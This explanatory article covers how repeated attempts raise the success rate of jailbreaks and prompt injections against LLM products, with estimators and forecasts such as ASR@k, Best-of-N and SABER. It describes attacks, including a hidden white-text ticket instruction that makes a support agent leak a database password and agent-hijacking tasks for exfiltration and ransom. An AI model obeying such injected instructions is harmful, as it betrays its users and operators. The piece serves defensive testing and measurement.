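# Recurring red-teaming of LLM products and how attack success rates change with repeated attempts

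## Background: attacks on LLM products and the tests run against them

Red teaming is the practice of attacking one's own system, by hand or with software, to find its failures before others do. Companies that build products on large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and AI agents) often red-team them before launch and summarize the results in one number, the attack success rate. That number is easy to misinterpret because the same attack can fail once and succeed on a later try.

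Suppose a company uses an LLM assistant with access to internal systems to answer support tickets. Before launch, a tester files a ticket with a hidden line, in white text on a white background, telling the assistant to fetch the main database password and include it in the reply. The assistant answers the ticket but ignores the line, so the tester records a failed attack and the assistant goes live. Some weeks later, a stranger files the same ticket, gets an ordinary reply, and keeps refiling it. The fourteenth reply contains the password. The company is invented, but the white-text ticket is a worked example in OWASP's *AI security testing*. OWASP is a non-profit whose lists of common software flaws are used by many security teams.

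The tester was right to record a refusal. The mistake would be to treat one refusal as a fixed property of the product.

### What an LLM product consists of

An LLM product is an application built around a model. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes the usual parts. An input filter screens incoming text. The product then joins the user's text to a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, such as what the assistant is for and what it must not reveal. It often adds material from an external knowledge base, such as the company's help articles. The model reads all of this as one text and writes a response, which an output filter screens before anyone sees it.

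Many products are also agents, meaning that software runs the model in a loop. The software prompts the model, carries out the action the model selects, such as a database query or an email, and includes the result in the next prompt. This is roughly the definition in the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). The support assistant is an agent, so a successful attack on it can leak a password, not just produce an embarrassing sentence.

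A safeguard is a defence outside the model, such as a check that blocks any reply containing a stored password. A system prompt instruction not to reveal the password offers less protection, because the model may not follow it. OWASP warns that controls which exist only in a system prompt "are not enforced against injection".

### Why the same input can give different outputs

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one by a weighted random draw. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gives the standard account of temperature, the setting that controls this draw: at zero the software should always pick the most likely token, and above zero it sometimes picks a less likely one. The model computes each new token's probabilities from the text so far, including the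 tokens already chosen, so an early draw can determine the rest of the reply. If the openings that lead to a refusal have a combined probability of 0.97, about three replies in a hundred will start some other way, and some of those may comply.

Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove the variation. Commercial LLM services still fail to give identical answers, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The largest cause is batching, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured this effect and found it negligible for tokens with a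 probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding alone will therefore rarely overturn a near-certain refusal, but it can change the outcome when the model was about equally likely to refuse or comply.

The rest of the model's input changes too, even if the stranger's ticket matches the tester's word for word. This input includes the help articles the product retrieved that day, the earlier messages in the conversation and the results of any tools the model called. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that cloud providers may also replace the model itself with a new version under the same name, without announcing it. OpenAI includes a "fingerprint" field in its responses to help customers track such changes.

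Random sampling gives an attack some chance of success on every try, even if the product stays the same. A new document, instruction or model version changes that chance.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its rules forbid. For example, a user might ask for forbidden instructions as part of a fictional role-play. The attacker is the user, and the rules usually come from the model's training or the system prompt.

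Prompt injection exploits the way an LLM product combines the developer's trusted instructions and someone else's untrusted text into a single input, because the model can't reliably tell them apart. In a direct prompt injection, the user supplies the untrusted text. For example, a customer might tell a bank's assistant to ignore its earlier instructions and then ask for another client's card number. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in content that the product reads while doing its job, such as a web page, an email or white text in a support ticket. NIST observes that the victim of an indirect injection is often the product's own user, who did nothing unusual.

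The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" overlap. IMDA uses "jailbreak" as the common name for direct prompt injection. NIST defines a jailbreak by its aim, which is to get around restrictions on output, and an injection by its mechanism, which is to mix untrusted text with trusted instructions, so one message can be both. The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters more here because it affects how easily an attacker can try again. A chatbot user can type another message, but someone attacking through a web page has to get the agent to read the page each time and may never learn what the agent did with it.

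### The anatomy of an attempt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses the "hijacking scenario" as its unit of testing. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate user task encounters data designed to divert it to a malicious injection task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. More generally, a scenario is one attack goal in one setting, such as getting an email agent to forward a confidential file when its user has asked only for a summary of the inbox.

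An attempt is one try at a scenario, from the attacker's input to a judged outcome; each of the stranger's fourteen tickets is an attempt at the same scenario. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out its parts formally for jailbreaks, and with small changes the scheme fits injections as well. It begins with a plain statement of the harmful request, P. The attacker may disguise it, which turns P into a new prompt τ(P). The target system L, running under a configuration φ, returns a response:

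R = L(τ(P); φ)

A judge J then assigns the value 1 if the response meets the criteria for success and 0 if it does not:

J(R; P) ∈ {0, 1}

The configuration φ covers the system prompt, the temperature and the other settings, so a result applies to a product as configured on a certain day, not to a model in general. OWASP therefore tells testers to use the same model versions, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to send attacks through the product's own interface so that the test includes its filters. The judge compares the response with the original request P, not with the disguised version, because a disguised prompt may ask for a poem or a puzzle, and the model can write a good one without providing what P asked for.

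The judge can be a person, another model or a simple program. For an attack that asks a chatbot for someone's phone number, OWASP suggests a rule that checks the reply for any series of digits. This rule takes little compute and gives the same result every time, though it would presumably also count an order number as a leak. With agents, the text of the reply may not show whether the attack succeeded. For the support ticket, the rule checks whether the assistant called the password tool and then sent data outside the company.

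### What a test before launch contains

NIST defines AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, often using adversarial methods. In practice, the term covers different activities. Security specialists may attack the whole application, including its servers and access controls, while others focus on what they can get the product to write or do. IMDA distinguishes red teaming, in which testers probe the system and react to its responses, from benchmarking, in which they run a fixed set of prompts and score the answers. Many pre-launch tests combine the two, and vendors often sell the combination as red teaming.

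OWASP recommends that a team start with a collection of known attacks and tailor it to the product. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, needs attacks that try to make it quote a price. The team pairs each attack with a way to detect success, adds variations in wording or encoding, and places some attacks in documents or tool results if the product reads untrusted content. It then runs the attacks, assesses how serious each success would be, and decides whether the company can accept the risk.

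IMDA describes several such tests on real products. Fourtitude, a company whose chatbots answer customers' questions in Singapore, Malaysia and Indonesia, gave the testing firm AIDX 68 seed questions on subjects such as race and religion. AIDX used LLMs to generate 680 adversarial prompts from them, applied ten attack techniques and computed a safety score from the attack success rate. For CheckMate, a volunteer-run WhatsApp service that helps people identify scams, the British firm Advai ran samples that included 300 from one public set of injections and 100 from another, and added 386 prompts written by people. Fixed prompts like these are static attacks, which stay the same whatever the product answers. The firm Prism Eval tested Changi Airport's enquiry chatbot with adaptive attacks, in which software rewrote the prompts based on the chatbot's replies.

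A team also needs a pass mark. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has a default of 95 percent safe responses. According to IMDA, the figure is below 100 percent because most users are benign and unlikely to attack persistently, and because no application can stop every creative or improbable attack. Agencies are still expected to investigate even a single failure where the possible harm is high. The default is defensible for a chatbot whose worst likely failure is a rude answer, but it would be a poor choice for the support assistant, where an attacker needs to succeed only once.

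### What the attack success rate is a rate of

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes the attack success rate (ASR) as a standard metric across the research literature, and adds that a score is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible. Chouldechova and colleagues call the name misleading because it suggests a share of attacks, while studies usually report the share of attack goals that testers achieved and differ in how many tries they allow for each goal.

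Attack success rate (ASR) can be measured per attempt or per scenario. Attempt-level ASR is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. Scenario-level ASR is the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt divided by all scenarios. If a test makes ten attempts at each of 100 scenarios and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the attempt-level ASR is 5 percent. The scenario-level ASR is also 5 percent if those successes are all ten attempts at each of five scenarios, but it is 50 percent if they are spread over 50 scenarios, one in each. Because scenario-level ASR depends on the number of attempts per scenario, k, researchers often write it as ASR@k, which here would be ASR@10.

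When each scenario is attempted only once, the two rates are the same, so there is no need to specify which one is reported. Many test frameworks make only one attempt per scenario. CAISI gives AgentDojo as an example, a widely used open-source framework from ETH Zurich that places agents in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services.

### The claim in two parts

The claim under examination is that one test before launch understates the risk from an attacker who tries many times. It combines two criticisms that NIST makes in a single passage on evaluations.

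One objection to these tests is that they allow too few attempts. NIST writes that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to people with "more time, resourcing, or luck". This would be true even if the product never changed, because responses are sampled and an attack that is refused once may succeed when repeated. Existing guidance partly meets the objection. OWASP tells testers to run the test set several times, and IMDA recommends looking at the worst run as well as the average. But a team that repeats its suite a few times is mostly checking that its score is stable, while an attacker needs only one success. Testers can calculate how fast the chance of a success grows with repeated attempts, but this growth matters for a given product only if the attacker can try repeatedly without significant cost, a condition CAISI attaches to its own version of the argument.

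The other complaint about pre-launch tests is that the product and its attackers change afterward. IMDA calls pre-launch results "only a snapshot" and advises teams to test again after significant changes to the model, the system prompt, the architecture or the connected systems. Attackers also invent methods that were not in any collection at launch, or look for weaknesses specific to a new model. More attempts before launch would not help here, because even a test with thousands of attempts covers only the product as it was that week and the attacks testers knew about then.

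The complaints therefore need different remedies. If a test makes too few attempts, its design is at fault, and a team can fix it before launch by running more attempts per scenario. Changes after the test require further tests, either at each release or on a schedule, as in breach and attack simulation, where software repeatedly runs known attacks against a live or staging system.

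## Why a small chance of success grows over repeated attempts

Suppose the support assistant leaks the password in 5 percent of its replies to the white-text ticket and ignores the hidden line in the rest. A tester who files the ticket once has a 95 percent chance of missing the leak. A stranger who keeps refiling it has a slightly better than even chance of getting the password by the fourteenth ticket.

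### One scenario, many attempts

Let p be the probability that a single attempt at a scenario succeeds. Assume that p stays the same from one attempt to the next and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case the attacker succeeds at least once, so:

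P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For the ticket, p is 0.05 and k is 14. The chance that all fourteen attempts fail is 0.95^14, or about 49 percent, so the stranger has about a 51 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The table gives the result for other values.

| Success rate per attempt (p) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
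| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |

The chance of at least one success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then flattens out as it nears 100 percent. If each attempt has a small probability p of succeeding, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has about a 63 percent chance of success. A safeguard that cuts p from 1 percent to 0.1 percent therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance. That may be enough protection if each attempt costs money or risks detection, but it may help very little if a script can send a thousand messages overnight.

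In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) study how many replies it takes a model to produce its first unsafe one. If the attempts are independent and p is constant, this number follows a geometric distribution with an average of 1/p, which is 20 attempts for the ticket. They suggest that such a number could help a company decide how many requests to allow each user.

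Repetition alone can be enough to get past a refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one, undisguised, 100 times to Llama 2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. They left the temperature at 0.8, their software's default. None of the 50 requests had succeeded in their baseline test of the same model. With 100 replies per request, the stricter of their automated judges found at least one success for half of the requests. The baseline of zero was clearly too low, although the exact share depends heavily on the judge because some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject.

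Comparing two attacks can also mislead when one gets more attempts than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for a rival. The study allowed its own attack 392 replies per request and the rival only one. By the formula, an attack with a p of just 1 percent would succeed 98 percent of the time with 392 attempts. The 89 percent is an ASR@392 and the 31 percent is an ASR@1, so the gap between them does not establish which attack is better.

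### Why the average rate is not enough

A test suite contains many scenarios, each with its own p. Using the suite's attempt-level ASR as p in the formula gives the correct ASR@k only if every scenario is equally easy to break.

If the attempt-level ASR of a 100-scenario suite is 1 percent, meaning that p averages 1 percent, its ASR@100 can still vary widely depending on how p is distributed across scenarios. If every scenario has p = 1%, each has a 63 percent chance of breaking within 100 attempts, so ASR@100 is about 63 percent. If 90 scenarios have p = 0 and the other ten have p = 10%, the 90 never break and the ten almost certainly do, so ASR@100 is about 10 percent. In the most extreme case, one scenario breaks every time and the other 99 never do, so ASR@100 is 1 percent.

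The correct method is to apply the formula to each scenario first and then take the average. With S scenarios, where scenario i has success probability pᵢ, the expected rate is:

ASR@k = (1/S) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k]

In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write the same average as an integral over the distribution of p. They show that the shape of this distribution near zero determines how the suite's success rate grows at large k, including whether it follows a power law.

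For any given average, variation between scenarios lowers ASR@k. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about concave functions, whose graphs bend downward. For such a function, the average of the outputs is never higher than the output for the average input. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k is concave when k is greater than 1, because it climbs steeply at first and then levels off. If p̄ is the average of the pᵢ, then:

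ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)^k

The two sides are equal only when all the scenarios have the same p. In the example, a scenario with p = 10% produces about ten successes in 100 attempts. All ten raise the attempt-level ASR, but only the first raises ASR@100, because the scenario already counts as broken after that. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper bound on ASR@k, and the true value may be far lower.

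Real models vary a great deal from one request to the next. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent each of 876 harmful prompts to small open models, 20 times per model, and had another model label each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Replies to requests for copyrighted text varied the most. For 89 percent of those requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies received the same label. None of the 15 prompts about self-harm varied that much, so a single p for the whole collection would not describe either group.

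The spread of success probabilities across requests can change even when their average stays the same. In an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models, Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 sampling settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20 percent at all but the highest temperatures, yet ASR@49 rose with temperature. The extra randomness made many requests less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but raised others from practically zero to slightly above it. These changes roughly cancelled out in ASR@1 but not in ASR@49, because a request whose chance of success per attempt rises from 0 to 2 percent has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts.

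For the same reason, the attack that works best on one attempt may not work best over many. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The one that makes random changes to the text of a request had the lower ASR@1 but the higher success rate by the fifteenth attempt. A team that ranks attacks by ASR@1 could leave out the one that a persistent attacker would use.

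When some scenarios get more attempts than others, the average success rate depends on how it is calculated. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, distinguishes two versions. The pooled rate is the attempt-level ASR, while the case-weighted rate is the average of each scenario's own success rate. Suppose a tester stops testing a scenario as soon as an attack succeeds. In one scenario the second attempt succeeds, and in another all 100 attempts fail. The pooled rate is 1 in 102, or about 1 percent. The case-weighted rate is 25 percent, the average of 50 percent and zero, and the scenario-level ASR is 50 percent. Stopping early gives the weakest scenarios the fewest attempts, so the pooled rate makes the product look more secure than it is.

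### Five hijacking tasks, 25 attempts each

An experiment that CAISI published in January 2025 shows that repeated attempts raise the attack success rate, but that differences between scenarios limit the gain. CAISI used the AgentDojo framework to attack an agent running on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024. At the time, the model was among the best in AgentDojo's tests at resisting hijacking.

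CAISI looked at five injection tasks:

- send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient;
- download and run a malicious script;
- send a two-factor authentication code to an untrusted recipient;
- send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was meeting that day;
- email the user's five largest cloud files to an outsider, delete the originals and the sent email, and send the user a ransom demand.

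With one attempt per attack, the average success rate across the five tasks was 57 percent. CAISI then made 25 attempts at each attack, and the average rose to 80 percent.

That is a large increase, but much smaller than the formula predicts if p is 57 percent in every scenario. All 25 attempts would then fail with probability 0.43^25, less than one in a billion, and ASR@25 would be practically 100 percent. So either p varied between scenarios or the attempts were not fully independent. CAISI's breakdown by task supports the first explanation, since attacks succeeded well over 57 percent of the time on some tasks and much less often on others. Both averages would fit if p were 0 in a fifth of the scenarios and about 71 percent in the rest, although many other patterns would fit too.

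The scenarios that survived may still be vulnerable. A scenario with a p of 2 percent has a 60 percent chance of holding through 25 attempts, and most such scenarios would break within 100. Stealing the user's files was one of the less successful tasks, but CAISI warns against dismissing it for that reason, since the damage would be far greater than from a stray email. Extra attempts also matter most for tasks like this. With a p of 5 percent, 25 independent attempts raise the chance of at least one success to 72 percent, whereas a p of 90 percent leaves little room for an increase.

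These figures describe one model from 2024 and do not apply to current products. They also leave out changes in attack method, which had a larger effect in CAISI's tests. New attacks written for the same model raised the success rate from 11 percent to 81 percent.

### Estimating ASR@k from a test record

A tester cannot observe p directly. The tester has a record of n attempts at a scenario, c of which succeeded, and wants to know how likely an attacker is to succeed within k attempts.

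Researchers who test code-writing models had already solved this problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, an early OpenAI model, on 164 programming problems. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of k generated programs passed its tests, and called the share of solved problems pass@k. Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems with one program each, and a version with further training solved 77.5 percent with 100. ASR@k is the same measure with successful attacks in place of working programs, so their estimator applies directly:

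estimated chance of success within k attempts = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k recorded attempts that contain no success.

Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at a scenario and two succeed. The tester can estimate the chance of success within three attempts by looking at every group of three that the ten attempts can form. There are 120 such groups, and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53 percent. Putting the observed rate of 20 percent into the earlier formula instead gives 1 − 0.8^3, or 49 percent, but this method's estimates are too low on average.

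Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut consistently underestimates the true value, and that some of the gap remains even when n is more than five times k. The reason is again Jensen's inequality. The observed rate c/n falls above or below p by chance, and because the curve bends downward, overestimates of p raise the result less than underestimates lower it. The group-counting estimator avoids this error. If the attempts are independent, any k of them chosen without regard to their outcomes are equivalent to k new ones, so each group has probability (1 − p)^k of containing only failures. The fraction of all groups that contain only failures therefore has the same expected value.

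The tester should apply the estimator to each scenario and then average the results. The tester must fix the number of attempts in advance, because a record that ends at the first success is not a fair sample. k cannot exceed n, and when k equals n the estimate is 100 percent if any attempt succeeded and 0 percent if none did. Estimates for k close to n are therefore unstable. Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem for k up to 100.

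### What zero successes prove

If none of the n attempts succeeded, the estimator gives 0 percent for every k. That accurately summarizes the recorded attempts, but p may still be above zero.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they give a new treatment to a few patients and none of them has a bad reaction. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive an upper limit for the true rate in this situation. A scenario with success probability p survives n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper bound:

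upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation on the right is the rule of three. After 0 successes in 200 attempts, the bound is 3/200, or 1.5 percent. If p were any higher, all 200 attempts would fail less than 5 percent of the time. The true p could be anywhere below the bound, including zero.

A scenario that held 200 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as the bound of 1.5 percent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 78 percent chance of succeeding at least once. For an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did, the upper bound on that chance is always 95 percent, because the calculation defines it that way. To lower it to 10 percent for an attacker with 100 attempts, the tester would need about 2,800 clean attempts at that one scenario. A convincing clean result therefore takes many more attempts than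 the attacker would make.

Most suites spread their attempts over many scenarios, so a result with no successful attacks limits only the average success rate across them. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested agents that manage computer networks against indirect prompt injection. Without a defence, the models took unsafe actions in 82.5 percent of attack scenarios. With a safeguard called a policy gate, they took none in 240 scenarios. The reported 95 percent upper bound on the average rate is 1.58 percent, slightly above the 1.25 percent from the rule of three because it uses a different method. The result is strong evidence that the safeguard helped, but the bound covers only scenarios like those tested. At an average of 1.58 percent, ASR@100 could be about 80 percent if every scenario carried the same risk, or 1.58 percent if the safeguard always failed in a few scenarios and never in the rest.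 A single pass through the suite with no unsafe actions cannot distinguish these cases.

Clean results still have value, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If a model produces harmful output for either 1 percent or 0.5 percent of prompts, a clean result on 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the choice is between 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks can give good evidence about common failures but very little about rare ones. A persistent attacker depends on rare failures, and small differences in their rate matter over many attempts. Over 1,000 independent attempts at a single scenario, a p of 0.1 percent gives a 63 percent chance of at least one success, while a p of 0.05 percent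 gives 39 percent.

### When attempts are not independent

All of these calculations assume that another attempt gives the attacker a fresh chance. Often it gives less than that, and sometimes more.

At temperature zero, an attack that fails once will usually keep failing, so ASR@k stays close to ASR@1. But when Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature zero, the label changed at least once for 5 to 12 percent of prompts, depending on the model, though some of those changes came from the judge rather than the model under test. At temperature 1, the range was 13 to 24 percent. A test at temperature zero can therefore give a misleadingly stable result if the product runs at a higher temperature.

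Cached answers remove the variation. Some products store each reply and return the stored copy when the same input arrives again. The stranger's hundred tickets would then produce one reply from the model and 99 copies of it, which amounts to a single attempt. Testing software that keeps a cache has the same effect, and the tester may mistake 100 identical refusals for strong evidence of safety.

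Earlier attempts in a conversation can affect later ones because the model uses the previous messages when it writes a reply. Davidov and colleagues give the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to regenerate an answer, where the new answer may depend on the previous ones even though the prompt is the same. An earlier refusal might make another refusal more likely, while a partial answer might give the attacker something to build on. The formula can therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance of success over repeated attempts, and a tester who wants independent attempts should start a new conversation for each.

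When an attacker repeats the same text, the replies may vary independently, but every attempt shares that text's strengths and weaknesses. Suppose that half the texts an attacker might write for a scenario never work and the other half work 2% of the time. An attacker who writes a new text for each of 100 attempts has an average chance of 1% on each attempt and a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who picks one text at random and sends it 100 times has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once, because half the time the text could never have worked. A tester's results from repeating a single text therefore may not generalize to the whole scenario.

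Attack texts differ this much in practice. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 384 attacks on a simulated application, then sent each one 50 times word for word. Many had success rates near zero, while others worked much more often. An attacker with a limited budget has to divide it between trying new texts and repeating promising ones, and a test that does only one covers only part of what the attacker can do.

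An attacker who rewrites the text after each reply changes p from one attempt to the next, so the formula no longer applies to individual messages. *Cortex* counts the whole sequence of messages as one trial with its own fixed budget. If an attack sends up to 20 revised messages, a tester can run the whole sequence 50 times, each time from a clean start, and record how many runs succeed. In the formula, p is then the success rate of a complete run, and k is the number of runs the attacker can make.

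## How success rates have been measured and forecast over thousands of attempts

The group-counting estimator counts successes directly and needs at least k attempts at every scenario, so measuring ASR@10,000 for a suite of 100 scenarios takes at least a million attempts. A few research groups have made measurements on this scale. Others have used the data to check how well a tester can forecast the result from about 100 attempts per scenario.

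### Best-of-N jailbreaking

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known measurements. The attack randomly alters the text of a harmful request, for example by shuffling letters, switching capitals or changing characters, while keeping it readable. It sends up to N variations and succeeds if any reply is harmful. The target's replies do not affect the next variation, so the attempts are close to independent, as the formula for repeated attempts assumes.

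The team used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and tried up to 10,000 variations of each. An LLM judged the replies, and people then reviewed every reply it flagged. The attack succeeded on 89 percent of the requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78 percent with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50 percent with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. When each request was sent only once and undisguised, 0.6 percent succeeded on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and none on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These models date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current models, but later researchers still use the data to study how success grows with repeated attempts.

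Attacking GPT-4o with 100 variations of each request succeeded for about half of the requests and cost $9. The success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 41 percent with 100 variations and slightly less than double that with 10,000.

With 500 attempts per request, the random changes succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as resending the plain text, depending on the model. The attack also worked at temperature zero, where most of the randomness comes from the changing input. Its success rate on text fell by less than one percentage point on one model and by almost 28 on another.

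Few of the successful variations were reliable, however. When Hughes and colleagues sent the successful text variations again, only about 30 percent of the replies were harmful. Best-of-N mostly finds lucky combinations of wording and sampling. This unreliability doesn't matter to an attacker who needs only one harmful reply, but a tester who replays a recorded success once to check a fix may get a refusal even if the fix didn't work.

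The difficulty of a request was much more stable across models. Requests that took many attempts on one model tended to take many on the others too, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8.

### A straight line on logarithmic axes

For most models, Hughes and colleagues found that one formula described the growth well:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR means ASR@N, log is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants that the researchers fitted separately for each model. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always multiplies −log(ASR) by the same factor, 10^(−b). Taking logarithms again gives a straight line in log(N), log(−log(ASR)) = log(a) − b × log(N), which a tester can fit to small values of N and extend to larger ones.

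For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success rates of 41 percent at 100 attempts and 78 percent at 10,000 give an exponent b of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53. That puts ASR@1,000 at about 62 percent and ASR@100,000, which nobody measured, at about 88 percent.

The team tested the formula's forecasts by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the success rate at 10,000. The forecasts were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text attacks, and 4.6 points when similar attacks with images and audio were included. They were accurate for models with low final attack success rates but consistently too low for the models that broke most often. On GPT-4o, the measured success rate grew faster than the power law predicted.

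### Why exponential failures average to a power law

A power law is surprising because, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts at a single scenario fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues checked the Best-of-N data and found this exponential decline for each request, even on models where the average over all requests followed a power law.

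An invented suite shows how both can be true. Half of its scenarios have p = 10%, a quarter have p = 1%, an eighth have p = 0.1%, and so on. At each step, p falls by a factor of ten and the number of scenarios halves. Applying the formula to each group and adding up the survivors gives:

| Attempts per scenario | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of scenarios still unbroken | 65% | 33% | 16% | 8% |

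After 100 attempts, nearly all the scenarios with p = 10% have broken, along with most of those with p = 1% and a few of those with p = 0.1%. After 1,000 attempts, the 1% group has broken, as has most of the 0.1% group. Each group shrinks exponentially, but a harder group half its size always remains. The unbroken share therefore halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.30.

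More generally, the scenarios still unbroken after k attempts are mainly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of scenarios with p below a small value x is proportional to x^b, then the unbroken share falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, −log(average ASR) follows a power law with exponent b at large k if and only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). The Best-of-N formula also uses −log(ASR), which is almost the same as the unbroken share once most scenarios have broken. At an ASR of 90 percent, for example, it is 0.105, and the unbroken share is 0.1.

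The hardest scenarios therefore determine the slope, because an easy scenario will have broken long before 1,000 attempts, whether its p is 25 percent or 75 percent. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the Best-of-N data, with success growing faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to that model had broken within the attempt budget, so there was no group of very hard requests left to slow the growth of the average.

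### Fitting the spread of p instead of the curve

If the spread of p determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that this is sounder than extending a straight line. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors of equal size, but the points on an ASR curve all come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are more precise than others. A power law may also hold only at large k, in which case a line fitted to the first few dozen attempts will have the wrong slope for later ones. When the team tested straight-line forecasts against data with 10,000 attempts per problem, some predicted success rates above 100 percent.

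Their own method assumes that p follows a Beta distribution across scenarios, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Near zero, its density is proportional to p^(α−1), so α plays the role of the exponent b. The method finds the α and β that make the recorded numbers of successes most likely. A scenario with no successes in 100 attempts still informs the fit, because that result is more likely under some Beta curves than others, and the tester does not have to assume that its p is zero.

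Kazdan and colleagues also divide the attempts unevenly, because the hardest scenarios matter most. The next attempt always goes to the scenario with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the one with the fewest attempts. This would bias a pooled success rate, but the Beta fit remains valid. The combined method came closest to the measured rates on AdvBench and on two sets of mathematics and programming problems. The team isolated the benefit of the uneven division only in synthetic data, so its contribution to these results is less clear.

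### Forecasting with SABER

Feng and colleagues developed the same idea for attacks in a method called SABER, published in January 2026. If p follows a Beta distribution, then for large N:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The part in square brackets does not depend on N, so the unbroken share falls in proportion to N^(−α). A tester who has already measured ASR@n can remove the bracket by dividing the unbroken share at N by the unbroken share at n. The result is the anchored form, which was the most accurate version in most of the tests:

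ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Suppose 100 attempts at each scenario break 40 percent of the scenarios in a suite, and the fit gives α = 0.3. For 1,000 attempts, (n/N)^α is 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5. The unbroken share falls from 60 percent to about 30 percent, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is about 70 percent. At 10,000 attempts, the forecast is about 85 percent. By the same formula, reaching 95 percent would take about 400,000 attempts per scenario.

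If α were 0.6, the forecast would be 85 percent at 1,000 attempts and would reach 95 percent after about 6,300. A larger α therefore means faster growth. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but its formulas are correct.)

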